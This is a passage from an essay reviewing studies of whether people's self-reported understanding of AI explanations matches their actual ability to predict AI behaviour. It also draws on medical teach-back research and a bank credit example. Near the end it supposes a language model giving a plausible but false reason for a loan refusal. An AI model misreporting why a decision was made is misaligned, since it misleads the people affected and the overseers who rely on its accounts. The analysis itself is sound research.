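| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.28 to 0.43 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | Mostly near 0, highest 0.25 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | Mostly near 0 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | Mostly near 0, highest 0.22 | 2 |

Participants' predictions were clearly less accurate at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than at 100%, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right.

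A correct explanation was not enough for many participants, even though they were well educated and had just practised with feedback. Baer and colleagues can't say why. Some participants described only the heatmap, writing for instance that the AI focused on the hot areas, and may not have realised they had to look at the shape of the curve underneath.

The ratings were most informative when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then the correlations were weak to moderate. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 participants who got at least 16 predictions right, and from −0.15 to 0.10 among the other 28. The ratings were therefore least informative about the people who most needed help. Baer and colleagues advise caution here, because both subgroups are small and they divided the group by the same scores they were studying.

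The near-zero correlations at 70% and 55% may only reflect how little understanding differed within these groups. Their accuracy scores had standard deviations of 0.131 and 0.125, close to the roughly 0.11 expected if everyone had guessed every answer. The 85% group provides stronger evidence that ratings can fail to track understanding. Its scores varied more (0.179) and some members predicted well, yet most of the ratings were still unrelated to accuracy. However, with 51 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.28, so we can't be sure that self-reports were less informative in this group than in the group with fully correct heatmaps.

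People usually can't tell how correct an explanation of an AI system is, which could be a problem for anyone who relies on their affirmations of understanding.

### Good predictions and wrong rules

Baer and colleagues counted a description of the rule as right if it mentioned local peaks or troughs, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the overall trend. Of the 23 people who predicted accurately with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

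Someone who has learned to associate certain shapes with certain answers may be able to predict the AI's answers without knowing what she is responding to. In Buschmeier and colleagues' terms, she would have enabledness without much comprehension. But an abstract pattern is hard to describe in a sentence or two, so some of the nine may have understood more than they managed to write. Any of them who agreed that she understood how the AI worked was right if understanding means being able to predict it, but perhaps wrong if it also requires being able to explain it.

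People who described the rule correctly were more likely to predict accurately than accurate predictors were to describe the rule. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 12 of the 14 people who described the right rule also got at least 16 predictions right. When the heatmaps were 85% correct, only 8 of 17 did. Someone could know that the AI looked for peaks and troughs and still pick the wrong one when the heatmap was slightly inaccurate.

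Some of the wrong descriptions were accurate accounts of a misleading explanation. If the shifted heatmap covered a stretch where the curve was rising, a participant could reasonably conclude that the AI looked for rising trends. She would have understood the heatmap but been wrong about the AI. Premise C fails here, as it does in the credit case, although the heatmap pointed to the wrong thing and the bank's explanation left something out.

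### How many claims to understand had a good score behind them

Baer and colleagues report in their text, for three of the four groups, the share of participants who agreed that they understood how the AI worked. If we count participants as understanding the AI when they predicted it correctly at least 80% of the time, these shares limit how many of the claims of understanding could have been true.

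| Correctness of the heatmap | Agreed that they understood the AI | Predicted at least 80% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 30 of 51 (59%) | 23 |
| 70% | About 20 of 50 (40%) | 0 |
| 55% | About 18 of 48 (37%) | 0 |
| All three groups | About 68 of 149 | 23 |

The published figures don't show how many of the 23 people who scored at least 80% at predicting the AI also said they understood it. Even if all 23 did, at least 45 of the 68 people who said they understood the AI, about two-thirds, scored below 80%.

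The 80% cut-off is a choice, and it is demanding, because someone who guessed would get 16 or more right out of 20 only about once in 170 attempts. A lower cut-off would count more of the claims as true. The 80% cut-off may also be slightly too strict, because the random part of a curve sometimes hid the peak or valley, so even a person who knew the rule could answer wrongly. But other standards need not be more lenient. Only 20 people in these three groups described the right rule, so at most 20 of the 68 claims (29%) were true by that standard. Requiring both a right description and 80% accuracy lowers the limit to 12 of 68 (18%).

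The limit also depends on which groups we include. Two of the three groups had faulty heatmaps, so only the first is relevant to a bank that explained its model perfectly. In that group, up to 23 of about 30 claims of understanding (77%) could have been true. If agreement were unrelated to accuracy, we would expect about 45% to be true, the share of that group who predicted well. Since ratings and accuracy were positively correlated, the real figure was probably between 45% and 77%.

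### How likely an affirmation is to be true

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the share of people who understand, *a* the share of those people who affirm that they do, and *b* the share of people who *don't* understand but affirm anyway. Then the probability that someone who affirms understands is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The top of the fraction is everyone who affirms and is right, and the bottom is everyone who affirms.

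Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank sends a confusing message that only 30% of its customers understand. Of those who understand it, 90% say "I see", and so do 40% of the others. Then 27% of all customers say they understand and are right, while 28% say so and are wrong, so an affirmation is true only 49% of the time. If the bank rewrites the message so that 80% of customers understand it, and the two groups say "I see" at the same rates as before, an affirmation is true 90% of the time (0.72 / 0.80). The same words can therefore be much stronger evidence of understanding after a clear explanation than after a confusing one.

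If *a* and *b* are equal, an affirmation is no evidence of understanding, and the probability is just *p*. The bank can't work out any of these shares from affirmations alone. If 55% of its customers say "I see", it might be that most customers understand but some are too shy to say so, or that few understand but many say so to be polite.

The formula also explains why the limit was so low in Baer and colleagues' experiment. The share of people who predicted at least 80% correctly fell from 45% in the group with the best heatmaps to zero in the group with the worst, while the share who claimed to understand fell only from 59% to 37%. Those claims would have remained good evidence if they had fallen as steeply as actual understanding.

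### Explanations that contain no information

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Joe Shymanski and colleagues used placebic explanations, which add no information. Their 189 participants chose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the largest total payout. A free online calculator supplied the right answers.

All participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answer after each one. A third received only these answers. Another third also received a placebic explanation from what the study called an AI agent, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. The rest received a useful explanation, for example that this person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. Participants then worked through ten new scenarios without explanations.

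| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People given useful explanations were about half a year closer to the right age per choice than people given placebic ones. Placebic explanations were no better than none. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain, since it was statistically significant for participants' bonuses but not for their average error.

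Participants were about equally satisfied with the agent whichever kind of explanation they received. They rated whether they enjoyed the agent, enjoyed working with it and were satisfied with its explanations, and the groups' averages differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Other questions came closer to asking people to affirm that they understood, such as whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios better. Useful explanations scored somewhat higher on these, but the results established neither that the groups differed nor that they were equivalent. The study is therefore good evidence that a bank can't find out whether its message taught customers anything by asking whether they liked it. It doesn't show whether asking if the message helped them understand would work better.

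The results for individuals suggest that it might. People who said that the explanations had helped them tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). However, participants gave these ratings after the test, in which they saw the size of each error and the bonus they had earned, so they already knew roughly how well they had done. In Chromik and colleagues' study, too, participants lowered their ratings most after seeing their results. The correlation therefore makes self-reports look more reliable than they would be from a customer who says "I see" as soon as the explanation ends.

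Shymanski and colleagues suggest that their findings apply best to systems that teach. Their participants used messages written by the researchers to learn how pension rules work, and the test did not require them to predict the behavior of an AI system that might have reasons of its own.

### Confidence in a language model's reasons

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied a language model's written explanations of its answers. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly. In each trial, they read a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an older model that the instructions called a robot, and then predicted its answer to a related question. In one example, the first question was whether all birds fly, and the second was whether some birds do. In the first phase, participants saw only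 the question and the answer. In the second, they also saw the model's explanation.

Before each prediction, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could reason about what the robot would answer. This rating is closer to an affirmation in a dialogue than an end-of-study questionnaire is, because participants gave it just after reading an explanation and before testing their understanding of it. They also rated what they could do with the explanation rather than whether they liked it.

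| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.614 | 0.634 |

Participants' confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale, but their prediction accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The result varied with the type of follow-up question.

| How the follow-up question differed | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
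|---|---|---|
| It included extra background facts | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| It replaced a key term with a related one | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| It changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| It changed an assumption ("if there were a president instead...") | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| A language model wrote it (average of three sets) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When the follow-up question changed an assumption, people did worse than chance, with or without the explanation. One participant pointed out that the explanation depended on all the conditions being in place, and that the new question had changed one of them. In another case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would classify police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead people away from a correct prediction.

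A rise in confidence can be justified even when accuracy stays the same. Someone may guess correctly at first and then find a good reason for her answer in the explanation, so she understands more although her score hasn't changed. Several participants wrote that the explanation supported the answer they would have given anyway. But when people had explanations, more than a third of their predictions were still wrong, and their average confidence was 4.38 out of 5. Many of the people who were wrong must therefore have been fairly confident.

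Hong and Roth interpret their results more positively, concluding that explanations help people anticipate what a model will do. But their evidence is stronger when other language models make the predictions. The gain in people's accuracy is so small, and the sample so modest, that it could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, but explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the rise. The study had no group that went through both phases without explanations, which would have shown how much.

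### Judging one customer and comparing two messages

A bank could use self-reports to decide whether one customer has understood, or which of two messages explains its model better. The evidence differs for these two uses.

The experiments give the bank little reason to rely on one customer's rating of their own understanding. In the best case, when the explanation was fully correct, Baer and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.43 between people's ratings and their accuracy. This means roughly that if the bank compared two customers with different ratings, the one with the higher rating would predict more accurately a little more than six times in ten. That might help the bank decide whom to call first, but it is too weak to show whether either customer understood. *Beyond Satisfaction* found a similar correlation, but its participants had the advantage of knowing their results.

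Group averages could be more reliable than individual answers, because individual rating habits tend to cancel out. Some people rate everything highly and others rate everything harshly, but if the bank assigns its messages at random, each message should get a similar mix of both. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the three groups ranked in the same order by the share who said they understood (59%, 40% and 37%) as by accuracy (0.690, 0.544 and 0.525). A designer choosing among those heatmaps by ratings alone would have picked the best one. She might still have badly misjudged whether the others were good enough, since about two in five people claimed to understand the AI in groups that hardly did better than guessing.

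Averaging people's reports of their understanding can't remove an error they all share. If a friendly tone makes customers feel that they understand, asking ten thousand of them will only measure that feeling more precisely. The problem seems worst in experiments that compare giving an explanation with giving none, because people may feel better informed just because they received one.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, report that people have consistently favoured single counterfactual explanations, which describe one altered case, in self-reports, while several studies found no improvement on objective measures. In their own experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI system. Some saw no explanation, and others saw scores for each feature, a single counterfactual or a range of counterfactual values. Everyone then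 predicted the AI's output for new houses. No group did significantly better than any other, including the group that saw no explanation.

Ranges helped people estimate the true price when they could also see the AI's prediction, and Röber and colleagues count this as better understanding of the model. But people can improve their estimates by relying on a good prediction without learning how the AI reached it.

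Truss and colleagues found that perceived understanding rose when they added text from a language model to visual explanations. All three of their hypotheses concern perceived understanding or perceived trust. They measured perceived understanding with a single statement, "I understand how the model works", and did not test whether participants understood the model.

The rise is well supported. It was about the same among the 75 participants who passed every attention check, and Truss and colleagues had found a similar rise in 63 other people with text from an earlier model. It is less clear what the rise means. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, which could be chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time puzzling over the chart. One of the texts, about a system that looks for defects in circuit boards, also mentioned that heatmaps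 had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone understand how it works.

Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks where the stakes are high. They compared having a text with having none, and in the same kind of comparison Hong and Roth found a large rise in confidence and almost no gain in accuracy. If Truss and colleagues had also shown each participant a new circuit board and asked whether the system would reject it, they could have begun to tell whether their text had the same effect.

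## What tests of understanding measure and what they miss

Tests can also mislead. The applicant in the credit case might correctly predict that the model will refuse a friend, but only because she thinks banks refuse nearly everyone. Or she might understand the explanation and still predict wrongly because she made a mistake in the division. Before we trust her answers over her "I see", we should know what kind of understanding each test measures and what else can lead people to pass or fail it.

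Speith and colleagues argue that explainable AI should think of understanding in terms of what a person can do. They put together six groups of abilities, drawing on philosophy, psychology, education and AI research.

| Ability | What it involves | Example from the credit case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information stands for | She knows that the 45% is her payments divided by her income |
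| Assessing | Noticing when an output is inadequate or unreasonable | She notices that the bank used the wrong income |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | She can say whether the model will accept a friend |
| Intervening | Working back from a result to the changes that would produce it | She works out that payments of 1,200 would get her accepted |
| Explaining | Giving the causes of an output or describing how the system works | She can say why the model refused her, including the age of her account |
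| Designing | Specifying a system's parts and how they work together | She could write the bank's rule herself |

They draw these abilities as a pyramid, with the more demanding ones higher up, but someone can have a higher ability without a lower one. A person might be able to explain exactly how the model reached a loan refusal and still be unable to assess it, because she doesn't know what a reasonable lender would do. People can also learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, which may be how some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well but named the wrong rule.

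No single test covers understanding, because having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. Leue and colleagues adopt the same account but require very little, since they define a person as understanding something if and only if she has "one or several" of the abilities. An applicant who knew what the 45% stood for would therefore understand her refusal, even if she had no idea what would have changed it. It is better to say which ability matters in a given case and test that one.

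### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

Researchers and teachers mainly use six kinds of test, and each has its own weak points.

| Test | What it reaches | How she could pass without understanding | How she could fail despite understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicting | She guesses, or says what she would decide herself | She makes a slip in the arithmetic |
| Predicting the effect of a changed input | Predicting, or intervening if she has to choose the change | She repeats the original result, and the change happens not to matter | She assumes that other inputs would change too |
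| Stating the rule | Comprehension of the system | She recites what she heard | She can't put what she knows into words |
| Spotting the system's errors | Assessing | She already knows the right answer | She knows how the model works but not how it should work |
| Explaining back in her own words | Comprehension of the explanation | She swaps a few words without grasping the sentence | She is nervous, or short of words |
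| Performing a task | Enabledness | She follows the system's advice | She lacks some other skill that the task needs |

Speith and colleagues argue that neither parroting nor a lucky guess exercises the ability being tested, since someone who parrots an explanation isn't explaining. They recommend asking people to reformulate the explanation, or to predict a range of altered cases, which makes luck less likely. But this doesn't help with a person who predicts well by solving the task herself. A good AI system often does what a sensible person would do, so she can predict its behavior by asking what she would do.

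In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they used language models in place of human participants. The language models had to predict how a classifier would label texts, such as whether it would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. On several sets of texts, they scored above 70% when given only the task and the category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the language models must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Three of the four language models did only slightly better with explanations, and the fourth did not improve.

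Replacing the category names with labels like "Class 1" didn't solve the problem. An "explanation" that only revealed which category each label stood for then scored higher than every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

People may pay more attention to explanations than these language models did, but they can take the same shortcut. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the classifier gets wrong. The bank could ask about a case where its rule departs from common sense. Many people would lend to a customer who has 11,800 left each month after paying 8,200 from an income of 20,000. But if his account is two years old, the model refuses him because his payments are 41% of his income. An applicant who relies on common sense instead of the limit will probably get this wrong.

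Questions about changed inputs allow another shortcut. Hong and Roth warn that a language model asked to predict another model's answer to a follow-up question may repeat the answer to the first one. Similarly, a customer who thinks the bank's refusal is final would predict another refusal, and would be right whenever the change was too small to alter the decision. A fair test needs some changes that alter the result and some that don't.

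Explaining back is harder to fake but also harder to mark. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants said aloud what an AI agent had done and why. The researchers labelled the parts of each account and counted them to measure its depth. A count like this probably favours talkative people. Someone who says "it sorted by date because I wanted the newest first" may understand the change as well as someone who talks for a minute.

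The choice of test can also affect which explanation scores best. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) treated forward simulation and spotting a model's use of forbidden information as separate tasks, and found that faithful explanations worked best for the second. A complete list of the bank model's inputs would let the applicant check that it hadn't used her gender, but wouldn't help her predict any decision unless it also gave the limit.

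### A prediction test and a decision task

People may also behave differently when they have a decision of their own to make. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 pictures of plates of food, with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

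In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, which is a form of forward simulation. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Each of these 65 saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
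| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

A designer who had run only the prediction test would have concluded that the two explanations were equally informative and that people preferred the similar plates. When people made their own decisions, they preferred the ingredient lists, and their ratings of how well they understood each recommendation didn't differ between the two kinds of explanation. But the similar plates did more to help them reject bad advice. This difference mattered most for the decisions, and neither the test nor the self-reports revealed it.

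Buçinca and colleagues suspect that prediction tasks force people to study the explanation, whereas people making decisions can save effort by following the AI. They repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

But this prediction test was weak. Participants could have scored about 75% by always giving the true answer, which was on their screens, but they averaged 64%. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this test than against forward simulation in general. The decision task doesn't measure understanding directly either. People got 46% right on their own, 68% with recommendations alone, and 74% when explanations were added. Much of the improvement therefore required no understanding of the AI.

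Later studies have also found that different measures give different results. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that a given feature attribution method helped people understand an AI system much more in some scenarios than in others. Baer and colleagues report that when Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap, which one came out best depended on whether they used self-reports, objective tasks or computed scores. Paterakis and colleagues cite a survey that found similar inconsistency across user studies in general.

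In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to work out an AI agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. They rated two kinds of explanation similarly for ease and understanding, but their accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points between the two. More confident participants were more often right with one kind and more often wrong with the other.

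If understanding consists of several abilities, we should expect different measures of it to give somewhat different results, and this does not show that only one measure is right. Because results can differ, a bank whose customers need to catch its model's mistakes should test those customers on cases the model gets wrong.

### Teach-back in medicine

Doctors and nurses have long had to check understanding in the middle of a conversation. One method is teach-back, in which the patient explains in her own words what she has just heard, the professional corrects any misunderstanding, and they repeat this until she gets it right. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed that their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly.

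Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back, and 19 of them found it effective, although only four were of high quality. In one emergency department, patients who had done teach-back recalled 82% of their discharge instructions, while the others recalled 70%.

Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, are more cautious. They reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants and found the best evidence that teach-back helps parents give their children the right dose of medicine. But most of these trials combined teach-back with other help, such as pictograms or a standard syringe. One trial isolated the effect of teach-back. It used pictures to show 85 parents and other caregivers how much toothpaste to use, and those who also did teach-back didn't come significantly closer to the right amount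 than the rest. The review also cites a recent meta-analysis of studies with adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge.

These studies show whether teach-back helps patients, not whether a good restatement proves understanding. A patient can say in her own words that she must take a tablet with breakfast and still not know what to do on a day when she skips breakfast. For practical skills, professionals can reduce this problem by asking for a demonstration instead.

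Teach-back can be hard for the person who has to ask for the restatement. Mälstam, Ytterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, interviewed and observed Swedish hospital staff learning the method. Some said that patients' restatements showed them what they needed to explain more clearly, but others found the method unnatural. In one conversation, a staff member hesitated, looked at some notes, and asked whether the patient had any questions instead of asking for a summary. The patient could answer no to that question even if she had not understood.

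### The case for asking

The applicant knows better than any examiner what puzzled her. Perhaps she already knew about the 40% limit and couldn't see why a colleague had got a loan at 45%. She would pass a test that asked about payments of 1,150, even though the bank's message hadn't answered her question. If the bank had asked her, she could have said that it hadn't.

But she can know what her question was and still be wrong about the answer. If she decides that her colleague must have a friend at the bank, she is no longer puzzled, but she is mistaken. Speith and colleagues want studies of understanding to exclude self-reports, because these can't separate a sense of understanding from the abilities that should go with it. That is right if the aim is to measure abilities. Self-reports are still worth collecting, though, because no test of her abilities would have uncovered her question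 about her colleague.

An explainee's purpose also determines how much she needs to understand, as Buschmeier and colleagues agree. Speith and colleagues therefore say that explanations shouldn't always aim for the abilities higher up their pyramid. In their hiring example, a rejected applicant who suspects unfair treatment needs to assess what led to her rejection. An auditor who checks the whole hiring system must also be able to predict that it will go on treating people fairly. It would be unreasonable to require the applicant to make that prediction in a test of her understanding.

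This is a reason to let the explainee choose what a test is about, but she can still be wrong about whether she would pass. If the loan applicant wants the cheapest way to get accepted, she needs to know about the exception for older accounts, even if she is satisfied with what she already knows. She may not realize that her goal requires it.

The most practical objection to tests is that they take time and can feel demeaning. Medical residents in *Improving Patient Health Literacy During Telehealth Visits Through Remote Teach-Back Methods Training* named time as the most common barrier to teach-back. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven studies in which teach-back improved comprehension and recall but lowered satisfaction, and in one of them patients found it "condescending". In *Enhancing communication skills for telehealth*, a nurse on an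 Australian helpline thought a caller who couldn't repeat the information had felt embarrassed and put on the spot.

Patients don't always react this way. In one study that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, patient satisfaction at a hospital rose from 30% to 77% after staff introduced teach-back. Another, a trial with 408 emergency patients, found no difference in satisfaction. The wording may matter. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends that doctors first say something that focuses on how well they and the patient are communicating, which may reduce the stigma.

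An AI system can ask questions at almost no cost to the bank, but answering them takes the customer time. The effort of checking should suit the purpose, as it does in ordinary conversation. The objection is therefore a good one against long or pointless tests, but much weaker against a single question before a customer makes an expensive decision.

Finally, taking a test can change what a person understands. The applicant may first grasp the limit while working out what would happen with payments of 1,150, so that her right answer reflects the question as well as the message. Buçinca and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the food decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction experiment, whereas most people who made the decisions silently had preferred the ingredient lists. Talking may have made the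 11 think harder about the explanations. But they were a small group, mostly graduate students, and they took part in person, so something else could have caused the difference.

This effect is useful to a bank that wants its customers to understand, and teach-back relies on it. In one study that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, 86% of 42 patients used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all did after a second.

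A quiz can add to what people understand, so a researcher who wants to know what the explanation achieved by itself has to separate the two effects. She could randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same message, quiz only one group straight away, and test both a week later. The results of the group without the early quiz would show what the message achieved alone, and the difference between the groups would show what the quiz added. A study of people with diabetes did something similar, giving patients education with or without teach-back. Those who did teach-back remembered more immediately afterwards, but no more than the others after two weeks. Asking people how well they understand can affect them too, because a customer who hears "Did that make sense?" may reread the message.

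### When to ask and when to test

The applicant is the best source on what she wanted from the explanation, but it takes a test to find out what she can do with it.

| What the bank wants to know | How to find out |
|---|---|
| What puzzled her | Ask her |
| What she wants to do with the answer | Ask her |
| Whether anything still seems unexplained to her | Ask her |
| Whether she knows what the 45% stands for | Test her |
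| Whether she can work out which payments would get her accepted | Test her |
| Whether she understands enough for her purpose | Ask what her purpose is, then test for that |

A short conversation can do both. Egenberg, Lie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced teachers of clinical communication for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*. Many recommended asking what the patient already knows and wants before telling her anything, then asking again afterwards. Many also recommended giving information in small portions and checking each one before going on. The bank's system could ask the applicant what she wants to know, explain the limit, and then ask what monthly payments would have got her accepted.

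One open question like this can be strong evidence of understanding. Suppose that half of the bank's customers understand the limit, and that 90% of those who do give the right figure. Only 5% of the others do, because a number is hard to guess. A right answer then raises the probability that a customer understands from 50% to about 95%. A right answer to the yes-or-no question about payments of 1,150 raised it only to about 66%. Reaching 95% with such questions would take four or five right answers in a row. Since 5% of those who understand slip on each question, only about 77% of them would get all five right. These figures are invented, and they assume that a customer's answers don't depend on each other.

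One question can check only one point, and a customer who can calculate her own limit may still not know how the model treats anyone else. A full examination can cover several abilities and many cases. That makes it worthwhile for a hiring manager who will rely on a system's rankings for years, but it would be excessive for most of the bank's customers.

The bank could still use a full examination to improve its message before sending it. It could pay a few hundred people to read the message and predict decisions for a wide range of invented customers, some with old accounts. If most of those who understood the limit wrongly predicted the decisions for customers with old accounts, the bank would have good reason to think its message left something out. It could then correct the message and ask each real customer only one question.

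## What is lost when an explanation is not checked

If the bank accepts the applicant's "I see", it saves her the time that even one question would take. The loss depends on how she would have answered and what the bank would have done with her answer.

### Misunderstandings that nobody repairs

An explainer who hears "I see" has no reason to try again. If the applicant thought the 45% was an interest rate, she leaves still believing it, even though the bank could have corrected her in a sentence. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what it takes to correct such misreadings, using a model that scored people who wanted a higher credit card limit.

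They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each looked at three explanations of one applicant's low score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how his score would change if one fact about him changed and the rest stayed the same. For each explanation, the interviewer asked four questions, such as which three facts had mattered most. No single explanation was enough to answer all four.

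The nine participants generally read correctly what the explanations displayed. When an explanation did not contain the answer to a question, they rarely said so and instead worked one out from their own assumptions. All nine used the curves to judge which facts had mattered most, though the curves do not measure that. Four assumed that the attribution scores showed which way to change each fact. One of them reasoned that because three facts had counted against the applicant, their values must be too low. But if having many loans had lowered his score, taking out more would be unlikely to raise it.

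More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. The interviewer next showed all three explanations side by side, and then offered a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. One person who had ranked the facts by their curves thought the attribution scores matched this ranking, and took that as proof that the curves could be read that way. Nobody had told these people what was wrong with their first reading, so they interpreted the new material to fit it.

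Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer to each question. If it can't, the chatbot points this out, gives the reason, and supplies an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who each saw either attributions or curves. Some had only the explanation and a short note about it. Others also had a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered nothing further, and the rest had the full Navigator. Then, without a chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. The right response to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

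| Unanswerable questions that people recognised | Explanation only | Chatbot that points out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had used a chatbot also did better on the questions that did have answers, which suggests they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. With attributions, those who had used the Navigator got 80.4% of these questions right, against 67.6% for people with only the explanation. The benefit may still be smaller outside the study, because people with only the explanation spent about six minutes less on the task. The Navigator also used a list of misreadings that included those from the interviews, and the test questions covered largely the same misreadings.

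The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. A bank that asked its customers only about ease of understanding would not have learned that some of them were drawing conclusions the explanation could not support.

The Navigator only responds to questions, which is a serious weakness here. Participants had to ask at least five about each of two example applicants, and 77.5% of their questions went beyond what the explanation could support. The Navigator can't help a customer who says "I see" and asks nothing. The explainer has to question her instead, and it would be useful to include "cannot tell" as an possible answer. If the bank asks what the model would do with a six-year-old account, a careful customer could reply that she cannot tell, because she has heard about a limit but not whether it is the whole rule.

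An explainer who asks whether someone understands also has to make good use of the reply. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) describes a study in which 277 people talked with Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, about a board game, the sleep cycle or black holes. In half the conversations, the researchers simply instructed the model to explain the topic. In the other half, they also instructed it to monitor the person's understanding and adapt to it.

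| | Plain instruction | Instruction to monitor and adapt |
|---|---|---|
| How responsive people found the model (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| People's rating of their own understanding afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions on applying the topic answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The monitoring version asked more questions to test what people knew, and people noticed that it was more responsive, but on average they understood no more. Their scores varied more, with more people doing very well and more doing badly, so the questions may have helped some people and hindered others.

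Part of the problem was how the system responded to confusion. According to the researchers' automatic labelling, people signalled confusion in only 14 of the roughly 140 conversations with the monitoring version. Its explanations then became easier to read when the topic was sleep or black holes but 37.8% harder when it was the board game, on an index based on long words and sentences. Fourteen conversations are too few to say much about any one topic. Fichtel and colleagues also used a single instruction that they had not tried to optimise, and current models may follow it better. None of the topics was the behaviour of an AI system. The result is best read as a warning that a system can appear to check understanding, and get credit for it, without teaching people more.

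*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Participants learned how a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some received all the explanations in a report, and others got the same material by choosing questions in a chat window. In a forward simulation test afterwards, those who had chosen questions predicted the model's outputs significantly better (p = 0.004), although the two groups rated their own understanding about equally.

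The researchers analysed only 107 of their 200 participants, excluding those who were inattentive or didn't finish. The advantage can't have come from the system checking people's understanding, because both groups practised on the same kind of test cases. It probably came from the questions people chose. Those who asked more what-if questions about single facts, such as what would happen if a person's investments had done better, tended to predict the model better (a correlation of 0.51). Yet both the best and worst predictors rated these what-if explanations as the least useful. If the designers had kept only the explanations people liked, they might have removed the ones that helped most.

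### False explanations that people understand

Misreading is a failure of premise B, and a good explainer can correct it. When premise C fails because the explanation is false, there may be no misunderstanding to correct. Suppose the bank's model ignored debt and refused everyone whose account was five years old or less, but a language model gave the applicant's debt ratio as the reason because it sounded sensible. She would understand the message, sincerely say so, and pass any quiz on its meaning. No one would discover that the explanation was false unless someone compared her predictions with the model's decisions, or she paid off her debt, reapplied and was refused again.

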